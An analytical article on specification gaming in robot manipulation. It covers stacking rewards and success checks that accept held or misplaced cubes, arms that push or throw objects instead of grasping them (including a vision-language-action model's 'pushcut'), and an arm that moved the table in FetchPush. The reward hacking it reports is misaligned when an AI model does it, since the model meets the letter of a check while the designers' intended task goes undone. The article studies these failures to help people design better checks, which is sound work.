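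The smooth stacking term makes this worse. At the flat grasp rate of 0.25 per step, holding the brick for 50 steps earns a reward of 12.5, and trying to stack it earns more on average if the attempt succeeds more than 31 per cent of the time. With the smooth term, the arm finally learned to carry the brick to its target, but setting the brick down then lost it twice as much reward.

Here the arm had grasped the brick and received the right reward for it, so it was not exploiting a loophole in any one condition. The mistake was in the relative sizes of the rewards, and the repair would therefore differ from the one for the flip. The designers could raise the reward for a finished stack. At 5 per step instead of 1, the break-even success rate in the first calculation falls to 12.5 per cent. They could also continue the grasp reward until the stack reward begins, so that the arm's reward never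 drops in between. If they want the arm to let go, the definition of success has to include it, as in *Compositional Transfer in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where the final task requires the arm to stack a cube and then move 10 cm above it.

### How the arm learned to stack

Popov and colleagues don't say how they fixed each of the three failures, but the reward in their appendix is presumably the result of those fixes. The reach and stack conditions use a point roughly at the centre of the first brick. The grasp condition uses a separate quantity, described only as the height of the brick above the table, so it is unclear from the paper which point replaced the faulty one.

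The researchers also tried to rely less on shaping by changing where episodes begin. In one variant, some episodes started with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the hand. Stacking is much easier to discover with the brick in hand, so the critic soon learns the value of a stack. With this change, even the version that rewarded only grasping and stacking produced some policies that could do the whole task. The arm still learned nothing when the only reward was for the finished stack.

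Another variant did make that simplest reward work. The researchers ran a controller that could already do the task for a random number of steps, then let the learning arm take over, so some episodes began with the stack almost finished. All the learning arms became reliable stackers within a million steps, about an hour on 16 robots, with no reward for reaching or grasping. Under the simplest reward, a flipped brick, an awkward grip or a brick that stays in the air earns nothing.

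The method needs a controller or a human demonstrator to supply the starting states. In this experiment they came from a controller that the researchers had already trained. That controller had very probably learned from a shaped reward, since the sparse reward had failed from ordinary starting positions. The method removes the grasp reward from the second round of training, but someone may still have to design that reward correctly for the first round.

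In the final tests, the trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Separate policies succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time at grasping alone and 98.2 per cent of the time at stacking a brick that started in the hand. If success at the two steps were independent, doing one after the other would succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time. The policy for the full task came within two percentage points of that, so awkward grips can't have lowered its success rate very much.

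## Later checks for a finished stack, and what passes them wrongly

A correct height test would have ruled out the flipped brick, but height alone does not define a stack. Krakovna and colleagues add two conditions in their 2020 post. The top face of the red brick has to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face has to be aligned with the top face of the blue brick. One way to write this in code is

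z(top_R) > z(bottom_R) and ‖bottom_R − top_B‖ < ε,

where top_R and bottom_R are the centres of the red brick's two faces, top_B is the centre of the blue brick's top face, z is height and ε is a small tolerance. A flipped brick fails the first condition, and a brick lying the right way up on the table fails the second.

The post warns that conditions like these are easy to miss. An arm that holds the red brick in place without letting go would still meet both of the post's own conditions, and so would a brick that is about to slide off.

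### What stacking tasks check

Current stacking tasks have quite different success conditions. In one *panda-gym* task (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021), an arm must stack two cubes at a target position, with the green cube on the red one. A task counts as done when the object is less than 5 cm from its target.

In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) work on a harder problem, in which a DeepMind robot arm stacks a red object on a blue one while a green one gets in the way. The objects vary in shape, and some have slanted sides. They remark that everyone can recognise a stack but that defining one for automatic evaluation is surprisingly difficult. The simulation code DeepMind released for this task, *rgb stacking*, includes a separate check based on which surfaces touch. RoboEval's *Manipulation Tasks*, which documents tasks for two-armed robots, relies on contact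 and grasping alone.

| Condition | Gallouédec and colleagues | ManiSkill, two cubes | Lee and colleagues | *rgb stacking*, contact check | RoboEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Within 5 cm of target | Centres 4 cm apart, give or take 5 mm | Upper object at least 2.5 cm above lower | Upper object more than 2 cm above lower | None |
| Horizontal offset | Covered by the same 5 cm | At most 3.3 cm | At most 3 cm | Less than 5 cm | None |
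| Contact | None | None | None | Upper touches lower but not the ground | Upper touches lower but not the table; lower touches the table |
| Release | None | Gripper not holding the upper cube | Gripper open | Robot not touching the upper object | Neither gripper holding either block |
| Stillness | None | Below 1 cm/s and 0.5 radians/s | None | None | None |

robosuite gives 2 points if the red block is stacked on the green one, but its documentation leaves the meaning of "stacked" to the code.

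### A held cube that passes

In an example with two cubes with 4 cm edges, the lower cube stands on the table with its centre at (0, 0, 2), in centimetres, so the centre of the upper cube should be at (0, 0, 6). The gripper is holding the upper cube with its centre at (3, 0, 6.4).

ManiSkill's two position tests accept this. The horizontal offset is 3 cm, which is under 3.3 cm, and the vertical gap is 4.4 cm, which is within 5 mm of 4 cm. The 5 cm rule accepts it too, since the distance from the target is

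√(3² + 0.4²) ≈ 3.03 cm.

But the cubes are 4 mm apart, and the centre of the upper cube is 1 cm beyond the edge of the lower one. If the gripper let go, the upper cube would tip and fall. ManiSkill's full check rejects the held cube because the gripper is still grasping it. The rule that Gallouédec and colleagues describe has no such test, so the held cube would count as a success.

The 5 cm rule would even accept two cubes of this size standing side by side on the table. With the red cube at (−2, 0, 2) and the green one at (2, 0, 2), the red cube is 2 cm from its target and the green cube is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47 cm from its own. The cubes also pass if the rule combines the two distances, as the paper's distance-based reward for stacking does, because √(2² + 4.47²) is about 4.90 cm.

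This is a weakness in the rule even if no arm exploited it, and the paper's results suggest that its arms did not. Success at stacking was still close to zero for all three learning algorithms after 1.6 million time steps. Even passing the check with the cubes side by side requires the arm to bring both to the same spot.

### Height and horizontal offset

Without its height test, the contact check in *rgb stacking* would accept two objects side by side, less than 5 cm apart, if the upper one had no contact with the ground. The check's description in the code still says that there is no constraint on vertical distance, so the programmers may have added the height test later.

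The height test also has to take the direction of the difference into account. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_pyramid* defines a task in which the arm puts a red cube next to a green one and lays a blue cube across both. The check has three parts:

- The red and green cubes must be within about 6.2 cm of each other horizontally, at any heights.
- The blue and green cubes must be within the same horizontal distance, and their heights must differ by more than 2 cm.
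- The blue and red cubes must meet the same two conditions.

A blue cube sitting squarely on the red one passes the check if the green cube is beside them, even though the blue cube isn't resting on the green one. A plain tower of three cubes also passes. The blue cube can even be at the bottom, because the code uses the absolute difference in height. These cases follow from the code, and there is no report of an arm that learned to use them.

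A tight height tolerance would exclude most of these arrangements, but it can also reject good results. D-Robotics' *block handover*, a copy of a two-armed task from the RoboTwin collection, requires the block's height to be within 1.5 mm of a fixed value. This works when every block is the same size and lands flat. Lee and colleagues couldn't have used such a narrow range because their objects vary in shape.

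Without a limit on horizontal offset, a check could pass an object at the right height wherever it was. In Lee and colleagues' task, the red object could be resting on the green distractor instead of the blue object. Their limit of 3 cm prevents this in most cases, but it also rejects some stacks that would stay up. In one of their sets, the red and blue objects are both rectangular bars. A long bar can rest securely on another with their centres several centimetres apart, but the definition of success requires the centres to be aligned, which they say is the main difficulty with this set.

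ManiSkill made the opposite choice. According to its documentation, the upper cube must be on the lower one to within half the cube's size, or 2 cm, but the code allows 3.3 cm. A plausible reason is that a cube can balance with its centre almost directly above a corner of the cube below, 2.8 cm from the middle, so a 2 cm limit would reject some stable stacks. The looser limit accepts them all, but it also admits some cubes that cannot balance, which the other tests must catch.

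### Contact, release and stillness

Position tests alone can't distinguish a cube resting on another from one hovering just above it. A contact test can, but it doesn't show which object bears the weight. RoboEval's conditions would hold for a block thrown against the side of another, at the instant the two touched in mid-air. They would also hold for a block leaning on the lower one and propped up by a gripper that was not gripping it.

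Contact is harder to measure on a real robot than in a simulator. Lee and colleagues tested real arms as well as simulated ones, and estimated each object's position from its colour in camera images. That is probably why their definition uses the opening of the gripper instead of a contact test.

The release condition rules out a cube that is still held, but some versions are stricter than others. ManiSkill tests whether the gripper is grasping the cube, so it might miss a finger that only supports an off-centre cube. The contact check in *rgb stacking* rejects any touch between the robot and the upper object, so it would also reject a good stack while a finger was still brushing against that object.

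With two arms, there are more combinations of arm and cube to check. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_stack_cube* tests whether the left arm is grasping the upper cube and whether the right arm is grasping the lower one. Neither test would detect the right arm holding the upper cube.

A stronger check requires the hand to move away. In *rgb stacking*, another sparse reward requires the gripper to be roughly 10 cm above the red object after stacking it. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar rule for towers of up to six cubes. The target cube has to remain stable within 3 cm of its goal, with the hand at least 10 cm from that position. The rule doesn't check the cubes underneath, but if the target cube stays in the air while the hand is that far away, something else must be supporting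 it.

Without a stillness test, a cube passing through the right position on its way to the floor would count as stacked. ManiSkill's limit on turning speed is 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second), which is high enough to pass a cube that has just started to tip. A lower limit would reject more tipping cubes, but also motionless ones whenever the fast simulator produced a false rotation reading.

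### Orientation, duration and identity

None of the checks in the table tests orientation. This is reasonable for plain cubes, which look the same whichever face is up, and a test that required one particular face would reject equally good stacks. An upside-down Duplo brick on top of another, however, is not properly stacked.

A height test can also reject some tilted cubes. If a 4 cm cube is tilted by an angle θ and its lowest edge is touching the cube below, its centre is 2(cos θ + sin θ) cm above that surface. ManiSkill's tolerance allows at most 2.5 cm, so it rejects tilts of more than about 17 degrees in that position. For tasks where tilt matters more, designers can test it directly. In robosuite's two-arm pot-lifting task, for instance, a lift counts only if the pot is within 30 degrees of level.

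A stack can exist for a moment by accident. To exclude cases where the red object is briefly above the blue one mid-episode and then falls off, Lee and colleagues give the arm 20 seconds and count a success only if the stack is there at the end. An arm that builds a good stack after five seconds and knocks it over at the nineteenth fails. The rule still checks only a single moment, so a stack that began to collapse just before the end could pass, although this would be hard to do reliably.

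Using the same rule as a training reward would give the arm a single reward value after 400 steps. When Lee and colleagues retrained their policy on data from real robots, one of their methods instead gave a reward at every step where the stack was in place. A brief accidental stack therefore receives much less reward than one that lasts.

The last condition is that the right objects are in the right places. Under the 5 cm rule, a stack of 4 cm cubes in the wrong order would pass if the tolerance applied to each cube separately, because each would be only 4 cm from its target. It would fail if the rule combined the distances, which would come to about 5.7 cm. ManiSkill's two-cube check avoids the problem by subtracting the green cube's position from the red one's, so the sign of the height difference shows which is on top.

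Checking that the right cube was stacked is easy in a simulator because the code already tracks which cube is which. The check is much less reliable when a learned model judges the stack from camera images, and *CriticHack* (2026) records arms that stacked the wrong cube when such a model provided the reward.

### Why stricter checks make learning harder

Each added condition makes an accidental success less likely. Suppose an untrained arm brings a cube into position in one episode out of 1,000, then releases it without disturbing it in one out of 20 of those episodes. The arm would receive a position-only reward about once in 1,000 episodes, and a reward with a release condition about once in 20,000.

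The six-cube experiment suggests how severe this can be. The arm received no reward until the target cube was in place. A method that broke the task into easier ones reached a success rate of 95.5 per cent, while a version without that step never succeeded during training. Most of the difficulty surely came from building the tower, not from the requirement to move the hand away, but both delay the first reward.

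*Knowledge capture, adaptation and composition (KCAC)* (2025) blames rigid reward conditions for a three-fingered robot's poor results on another stacking task. It recommends encouraging the robot early instead of withholding all reward until its actions are perfect.

This is good advice for the training reward, but the success check need not be loose as well. A designer can reward a held cube during training and still not count it as a finished stack. If the arm learns never to let go, the strict check will at least report a failure. If the designer uses the same loose rule for both, the arm learns the false stack and the evaluation counts it as a success.

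### False stacks and false successes on record

Most of the false stacks above are inferred from the published rules. There are far fewer documented cases in which training produced one.

The clearest case comes from *Text2Reward* (2023), where a language model wrote the reward code for stacking one cube on another in an earlier version of ManiSkill. With the first version of the code, the robot placed the cube on the other one but did not release it. A person watching the result wrote that the robot should let go after stacking, and the model added a term to reward release. The robot then succeeded some of the time. After a request for a denser reward, the model revised the code again and also rewarded release once the cube was in place and stable.

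This case is close to the held brick of 2017, except that a language model made the omission and a person had to look at the behaviour to find and explain it. The gaming was fairly mild, since the cube did end up on the other one. The weakness was in the training reward, which is separate from ManiSkill's own success check.

Checks can also give false passes when nothing has been trained to exploit them. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) used scripted controllers to pass a cube between two simulated arms, while randomly varying friction and the cube's starting position. A test based only on the robot's own sensors sometimes reported success when the simulator's record of the cube showed a failure, usually because the cube was in the wrong place. Since the controllers were fixed, these were ordinary errors and not specification gaming, but an arm trained with that test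 as its reward could have learned to produce them.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of success checkers in simulated manipulation, calls a false pass a "phantom success". In one example, the task is to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success as soon as the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm off the table. The opposite error, a "silent failure", can arise when a robot completes a task in a way the programmer did not expect.

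The audit also points to a gap in how designers test their checks. RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a starting configuration for evaluation only if a scripted expert passes the check from there. This confirms that the check accepts at least one correct performance, but a check that accepted everything would also pass this test, so designers also need examples that should fail. Lee and colleagues illustrate three for their own definition: centred objects with the gripper closed, an upper object too far to one side, and an upper object that is too low.

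## Pushing and throwing instead of grasping, 2017 to 2025

A robot arm has to get a cube off the table to stack it. Many other tasks only require an object to end up in a particular place, and if that place is on the same table, the arm can push the object there. Designers who want the arm to pick the object up can choose targets that a push can't reach, put obstacles in the way, or check for a grasp. When designers did none of these, trained arms sometimes pushed the object instead of picking it up.

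### Why pushing is easier to learn

To push a block towards a target, the gripper has to come down on the far side of the block from the target and then move towards it. The fingers can be open or shut, and it doesn't matter much where they touch the block. To grasp the block and carry it, the gripper has to open, move directly over the block, come down around it, close, and stay closed all the way to the target, and a mistake at any step can leave the block on the table.

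If random movement got each of these steps right one time in ten, independently of the others, a two-step push would happen once in 100 attempts and a five-step grasp once in 100,000. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so these figures only illustrate the gap.

Pushing also improves gradually. A push that stops halfway or veers off still moves the block, so a small change to the movement can bring the block closer to the target, while a partial grasp usually achieves nothing. Fingers that come down in the wrong place tend to knock the block sideways, so an arm that is bad at grasping gets plenty of practice at pushing.

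The reward can add to this advantage. If the arm loses a point on every step until the block reaches the target, a push that takes 10 steps scores −10 and a carry that takes 20 scores −20. Pushing may be the better policy when the target is on the table.

### The choice of targets

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm at OpenAI on three tasks, all with a sparse reward of 0 or −1, like the one in *Pick And Place*. Their paper, *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduced goal relabelling, which trains on a failed attempt as if the position reached had been the goal. OpenAI released a revised version of the third task a year later.

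| Task | Where the target is | What can earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | On the table | Pushing or rolling the box, since the fingers are locked |
| Sliding | On a slippery table, out of reach | Hitting a puck so that it slides and stops at the target |
| Pick-and-place, 2017 | In the air | Lifting the box to the target |
| Pick-and-place, 2018 | On the table or in the air | Pushing or carrying for targets on the table, lifting for the rest |

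The reward code uses only the object's position and does not check for a grasp. In the 2017 version of pick-and-place, the arm had to lift the box only because every target was in the air. The set of targets is therefore as much a part of the specification as the reward formula.

Putting every target in the air ruled out pushing, but Andrychowicz and colleagues then could not train any successful policy from ordinary starting positions. They recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from it. Popov and colleagues similarly started some stacking episodes with the brick in the hand.

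According to a footnote in the 2017 paper, the researchers later found that training also worked without the recorded state if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) used this mix of targets in the public version of the task and no longer started episodes with the box already grasped. Neither footnote explains why the easier targets on the table help. Presumably the arm gets its first rewards by pushing the box to them, and the critic learns from those rewards that the score depends on the distance between box and target, which also holds for targets in the air.

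The price is that some episodes no longer require a grasp. If a share q of the targets lies on the table, a policy that pushes perfectly and never lifts anything has a success rate of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

With half the targets on the table, it levels off at 50 per cent. (Plappert and colleagues don't give the share, so this is only an illustration.) The true ceiling would be slightly higher because the task allows an error of 5 cm, and a box on the table can be that close to a target just above it. If the airborne targets were spread evenly over heights up to 45 cm, about one in nine would be low enough, and the ceiling would be

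0.5 + 0.5 × (5 / 45) ≈ 56 per cent.

A success rate of 50 per cent could therefore come from an arm that always succeeds when the target is on the table and never when it is in the air, or from one that can grasp but drops the box half the time. Reporting success rates separately for the two groups of targets would distinguish these cases.

An arm that levels off at 50 per cent has not yet learned to grasp, which is a different problem from the flipped Lego brick. To get from flipping to stacking, that earlier arm had to give up reward it was already earning. Here the policy receives the target's coordinates, so it can push when the target is on the table and try something else when the target is in the air. Pushing scores about −50 in a 50-step episode with an airborne target, so a failed grasp scores no worse.

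The robotics researcher Irpan (2018) makes a similar distinction in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Irpan uses "reward hacking" only for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one, and argues that policies much more often settle on a poor strategy because they explored too little. By that standard, the arm's failures in the air are not reward hacking.

The arm's successes on the table are more debatable. Plappert and colleagues describe the task as grasping a box and moving it to the target, even though the target may be on the table. An arm that pushes the box there earns the full reward without grasping it. If the designers cared about the grasp in every episode, this is a mild form of specification gaming, and raising all the targets would fix it. More likely they cared about the final position and wrote "grasp" because most of the task requires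 one.

### A box bounced over a wall

In *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019) presented a shortcut of this kind as an achievement. They modified OpenAI's sliding task so that the arm had to move a box past an obstacle, either a wall 3 cm high or a ditch 2.5 cm wide. The target lay beyond the arm's reach, so the arm could not carry the box there, and the obstacle was meant to stop it from sliding or rolling the box.

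The researchers expected the arm to throw the box, but it first learned to punch it. The gripper pressed the box hard against the table, and when it let go, the box sprang up and over the obstacle. Vargas and colleagues say the arm learned this sooner than throwing because throwing takes more dexterity with the gripper.

With more training, the arm also learned to grab the box and throw it. Each episode lasted 60 steps, and the arm lost a point for every step on which the box was more than 5 cm from the target. The best attempts scored about −10, since the gripper needed around six steps to reach the box and another four or five to launch it. Throwing often, but not always, scored better than punching. In the wall experiment, the arm was more likely to punch when the target was far away.

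Vargas and colleagues define creativity as autonomously finding novel solutions to overcome obstacles and achieve a given goal. They chose a sparse reward partly because a shaped one would have led the robot towards their own solution. On these terms, the arm did not game the specification, because they had asked for the box to reach the target and left the method open.

The study is weaker on physics. The researchers describe the box as flexible and say that the arm discovered this without receiving the box's elasticity as an input. But they ran the experiment only in MuJoCo, which lets objects sink slightly into each other under pressure and then pushes them apart. A real box might not spring back in the same way, in which case the punch would be an exploit of the simulator. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the simulation limits their study.

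### The hammer thrown at the nail

Irpan heard the hammer story from a researcher who gave a talk about training a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The robot was supposed to use the hammer, but the reward at first measured how far the nail had gone into the hole. The robot left the hammer where it was and "used its own limbs to punch the nail in".

The researchers then added a reward for picking up the hammer and trained the policy again. This time the robot picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

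The original reward rested on the assumption that only a hammer could drive the nail. In the simulation a fist was enough, perhaps because a simulated hand feels no pain and doesn't break. The added term rewarded only the first step of using a hammer, so the robot did that step and went back to driving the nail in whatever way worked. A better condition would require the hand to be holding the hammer when its head strikes the nail. That would exclude both the punch and the throw, though perhaps not leaning on the hammer to press the nail in.

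Irpan calls the hammer story and two similar ones second-hand, had not seen a video of any of them, and names neither the researcher nor the talk. Irpan found them plausible after years of similar trouble with reinforcement learning. But the same essay describes the flipped brick's reward as depending on how high the brick was, a version Krakovna later corrected, so the details of the hammer reward may be inexact too.

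### SimpleVLA-RL and "pushcut"

The fullest account of pushing instead of grasping dates from September 2025 and involves a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Unlike the arms in the earlier cases, this robot had been trained on many correct demonstrations of the task before reinforcement learning began.

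In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) set out to improve such models through trial and error. They used OpenVLA-OFT, which combines vision encoders with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their main tests included 12 of the 50 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, which varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and instruction wording between episodes.

The model first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each task. It then practised in 1,000 simulated scenes per task, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. It received no reward for reaching, grasping or lifting. The researchers tested the trained model on 100 other scenes per task.

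Average success on the 12 tasks rose from 38.3 to 68.8 per cent. Success on Move Can Pot, where the robot has to put a can beside a pot, rose from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent.

All the demonstrations of Move Can Pot show the robot grasping the can, moving it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can into place instead. It did the same on Place A2B Left and Place A2B Right, where one object must end up to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues named the behaviour "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut.

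SimpleVLA-RL presents the pushing as a discovery and as evidence that reinforcement learning can find strategies missing from the demonstrations. The paper compares it to the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model also trained with rewards for final outcomes. It credits the simple reward, which is the same for a push as for a grasp and so leaves the model free to explore.

### How pushing displaced the demonstrated grasp

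Equal rewards explain why the model was free to push, but not why it came to prefer pushing. The reason is probably that pushes succeeded more often. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs a group of attempts from the same starting scene and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive Aᵢ and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every Aᵢ is zero, and Li and colleagues discard the group.

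Take a group of eight attempts, the number in their sample code. Suppose six are grasps, of which one succeeds, and two are pushes, which both succeed. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure 0.375 below. Adding these up for each method gives

grasps: 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = −1.25

pushes: 2 × 0.625 = +1.25.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the signs. Roughly speaking, this group makes pushing more likely and grasping less likely, even though a successful grasp earned the same reward as a successful push. If this difference repeats over many groups, pushing can replace grasping.

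The published formula may give pushing a second, small advantage. It divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each action in a short success gets more credit than one in a long success. This would favour pushing if it is quicker, as Li and colleagues suggest when they call it more efficient.

The model still had to produce some pushes before training could reinforce them. A few may have been failed grasps that happened to shove the can the right way. Li and colleagues also changed the algorithm to encourage exploration. They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of actions is, from 1.0 to 1.6. They let rare actions become likely faster by raising the limit on how much an action's probability can grow before the algorithm stops reinforcing it, from 20 to 28 per cent. They also removed a penalty for drifting away from the starting model,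 partly because it could discourage new behaviour. That penalty would have pulled the model back towards the demonstrated grasp.

Even so, the model did not discover pushing from nothing. The researchers repeated the experiment with fewer demonstrations and measured the success rate, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Demonstrations per task | Move Can Pot | Place A2B Left | Place A2B Right |
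|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 9.4 → 51.6 | 7.8 → 25.0 | 7.8 → 27.2 |
| 1,000 | 28.1 → 61.2 | 37.5 → 45.3 | 28.7 → 37.5 |

Without demonstrations, the model never succeeded by any method, so every attempt scored 0 and gave it nothing to learn from. Pushing may be easier than grasping, but the model still has to pick the right object and the right destination. It apparently learned to do so from demonstrations of grasping.

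Li and colleagues show pushcut in pictures but don't report how often the trained model pushed, so readers can't tell how much of the 33-point gain on Move Can Pot came from pushing and how much from better grasping. They tested their method on real arms, but not on any of the three tasks where they saw pushcut, so there is no evidence on whether the pushes would work with a real can and real friction.

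One of the models compared in *Faster-WAM* (2026) succeeds on Move Can Pot 96 per cent of the time in plain scenes and 98 per cent in randomised ones, but these success rates don't show whether the robot picks up the can.

### What the Move Can Pot check accepts

RoboTwin has a separate success checker for each task. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, used Move Can Pot in later experiments and describe its conditions. The can has to be upright, the robot must have released it, and it has to be in the target region beside the pot. (Because the region is beside the pot, there is also the option of shoving the pot, which they record as a cheat.)

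The check therefore covers more than position, but all its conditions concern the scene when the robot has finished, not how the can got there.

The upright condition makes pushing harder, since a can may topple if the gripper hits it too high, but the release condition does nothing to prevent pushing. In a stacking task, a release test usually follows a lift, because the upper cube could hardly have got onto the lower one without being lifted. On a flat table, a gripper can pass the test even if it never held the can.

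*ComManip* (2026) counts another RoboTwin task, stamping, as done when both grippers are open and the stamp is within 2 cm of its target, measured in the plane of the table. As described, these conditions would accept a stamp that the robot had pushed across the table without picking it up, though this is an inference from the conditions and not a recorded case.

### When a push is a valid solution

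If the designers wanted the can beside the pot and didn't mind how it got there, pushing is a good solution. It avoids the risk of dropping the can, and a person clearing a table might well do the same. Li and colleagues also have a practical reason not to specify the method, since rewards for intermediate steps must be written separately for each task.

Pushing the can completes only part of the task if the instruction includes picking it up. *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide from the Chinese technology company Baidu, reproduces RoboTwin's task descriptions. In Move Can Pot, the robot must "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot", which the description breaks down into grasping the can and moving it upward before placing it. The descriptions of the two A2B tasks also require a grasp.

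The descriptions may not be what the model received, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem that pushcut breaks the instruction. Many of them mention programming functions and advise on gripper settings, so they read like directions for writing the program that produces the demonstrations. The model gets a separate instruction whose wording varies, and Li and colleagues don't quote one when they discuss pushcut. A push would satisfy an instruction like "Move the can next to the pot" but not one like "Pick up the can and put it next to the pot."

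The wording of the instruction matters more for a VLA model than for the earlier arms, which received only numbers. If the instruction is to "pick up" an object and a push earns the full reward, training teaches the model that it can ignore those words. That could be a nuisance on other tasks where the object does need to be picked up.

A push can also be wrong when nothing in the instruction rules it out. The can might be open and full, the table might scratch, or something might be in the way. None of this applies in the simulation, so the checker didn't need to test for it.

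Li and colleagues compare their model's 61.2 per cent on Move Can Pot with 41.0 for π₀ and 33.0 for RDT, two other VLA models that had only imitated demonstrations. Those models presumably tried to grasp the can. The scores fairly compare how often the can ends up beside the pot, but they probably overstate the first model's relative skill at picking things up, because it found an easier way to do the task.

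A designer who does want a grasp could try giving a small bonus for lifting the can, but this may not be enough. In the group of eight attempts above, suppose the one successful grasp earns 1.2 instead of 1. The average reward becomes 0.4, and the totals are

grasps: 0.8 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.2

pushes: 2 × 0.6 = +1.2.

Training still favours pushing, because most grasps fail and only successful ones earn the bonus. If the checker instead requires a lift, both pushes earn 0 and the average falls to 0.125. Relative to that average, the grasps total 0.875 − 5 × 0.125 = +0.25 and the pushes −0.25, so training favours grasping. But the group now contains one success instead of three, and more groups will contain none, which gives the model nothing to learn from. A more natural fix would be to put the pot on a raised surface in some scenes, which would make lifting necessary, as OpenAI's airborne targets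 did.

It would also help to know whether the model can still grasp the can after learning to push it. A low barrier between the can and the pot, like the 3 cm wall that Vargas and colleagues used, could test this. If the model picks up the can, it has kept the skill it learned from the demonstrations and pushes only where pushing works, but if it pushes the can into the barrier, it has replaced that general skill with one that needs a clear table.

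## Moving the table or the reference object instead of the target, 2018 to 2026

The robot that learned pushcut moved the can, but other arms have earned their reward by leaving the object where it was and moving something else, such as the table underneath it. In these cases the reward depended on the distance between two points. The designers expected the arm to move one particular point closer to the other, but it closed the distance by moving the table or another object that they had assumed would stay put.

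### The table in FetchPush

The first case dates from 2018 and comes from FetchPush, an OpenAI task in which a simulated arm with locked fingers has to push a block to a target on a table. One arm got the block to the target by moving the table. We know of this from a one-sentence entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Victoria Krakovna maintains. Matthew Rahtz submitted the entry, and its source is issue 920 in the code repository of OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of training tasks, where someone named Chopra reported the behaviour.

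We learn from that sentence that the arm had trained with goal relabelling and moved the table itself. We don't learn whether it pushed the table's edge or pressed down on the top and dragged, how far the table moved, or how many training runs ended this way. Plappert and colleagues, who released the task, describe the usual result of training as a mixture of pushing and rolling, so moving the table was probably uncommon.

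The reward, taken from *Pick And Place*, is 0 if the block is less than 5 cm from the target and −1 otherwise, with both positions measured in coordinates fixed to the room. The table's position isn't part of the reward or the policy's observations, which cover only the gripper and the block. Leaving it out makes sense if the table can't move. OpenAI also offers a dense version of the reward, equal to minus the distance from block to target, which a policy could exploit just as well by moving the table.

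### How goal relabelling credits a moving table

Goal relabelling, as OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* puts it, means pretending after a failure that the outcome had been the goal all along. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The program chooses a target g, and the arm acts for 50 steps.
2. The program stores every step with its reward for the target g.
3. It looks up where the block ended and calls this position g′.
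4. It runs the reward code again on the same steps, with g′ in place of g, and stores this second copy as well.
5. The learning algorithm trains on both copies. The policy receives the target as an input, so the second copy teaches it how to act when g′ is the target.

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify the fourth step by pointing out that the target influences the arm's actions but not the physics, so the same movements would have put the block in the same place whatever the target was. Their most successful version relabels each step with four positions that the block reached later in the same episode, instead of only its final position.

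Suppose the block starts at 0 cm and the target is at 15 cm. The gripper presses on a loose table and, from step 21, drags it towards the target at 1 cm per step for seven steps. The block moves with it and ends at 7 cm, 8 cm short of the target, so the original copy of the episode scores −50.

The target in the relabelled copy is at 7 cm. The block comes within 5 cm of it at step 23, after moving 3 cm. The first 22 steps therefore score −1 each and the other 28 score 0, for a total of −22. The critic learns from this copy that dragging the table is a good way to get the block to 7 cm. The rewards would be the same if the gripper had pushed the block directly, because the code reads only the block's position.

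Relabelling helps little when the block stays put. If the arm moves without touching anything, the block ends where it started, and the relabelled reward is 0 on every step whatever the arm does. The same is true if the block is never more than 5 cm from its final position, so the arm has to move it farther than that for the reward to differ usefully between steps. To push the block directly, the gripper has to find it and come down on the correct side, whereas it can drag the table from almost anywhere on the tabletop. If the simulated table slid easily, moving it may well have been the easier skill to discover.

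Relabelling made the loophole easier to find, just as it makes a proper push easier to find. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that DDPG could not solve any of their three tasks without relabelling. The loophole exists even without relabelling, because a table that carries the block to the original target still earns a reward of 0.

It could also make a wild blow to the table look better than it is. Plappert and colleagues describe a hypothetical action that sends the arm to a random state and ends the episode. Such an action looks perfect in hindsight, because wherever the arm ends up becomes the goal. The same reasoning applies to a blow that sends the block to one of ten places at random. As a way of reaching any chosen place, it works 10 per cent of the time. With four relabelled copies for every original, the critic would see it succeed in

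(4 × 1 + 1 × 0.1) / 5 = 82 per cent

of its training examples. Plappert and colleagues had not noticed this problem in practice. The arm in Krakovna's list probably didn't depend on it either, since it reached the targets it was given, which suggests that it could control where the table went.

### Whether anyone fixed the table in place

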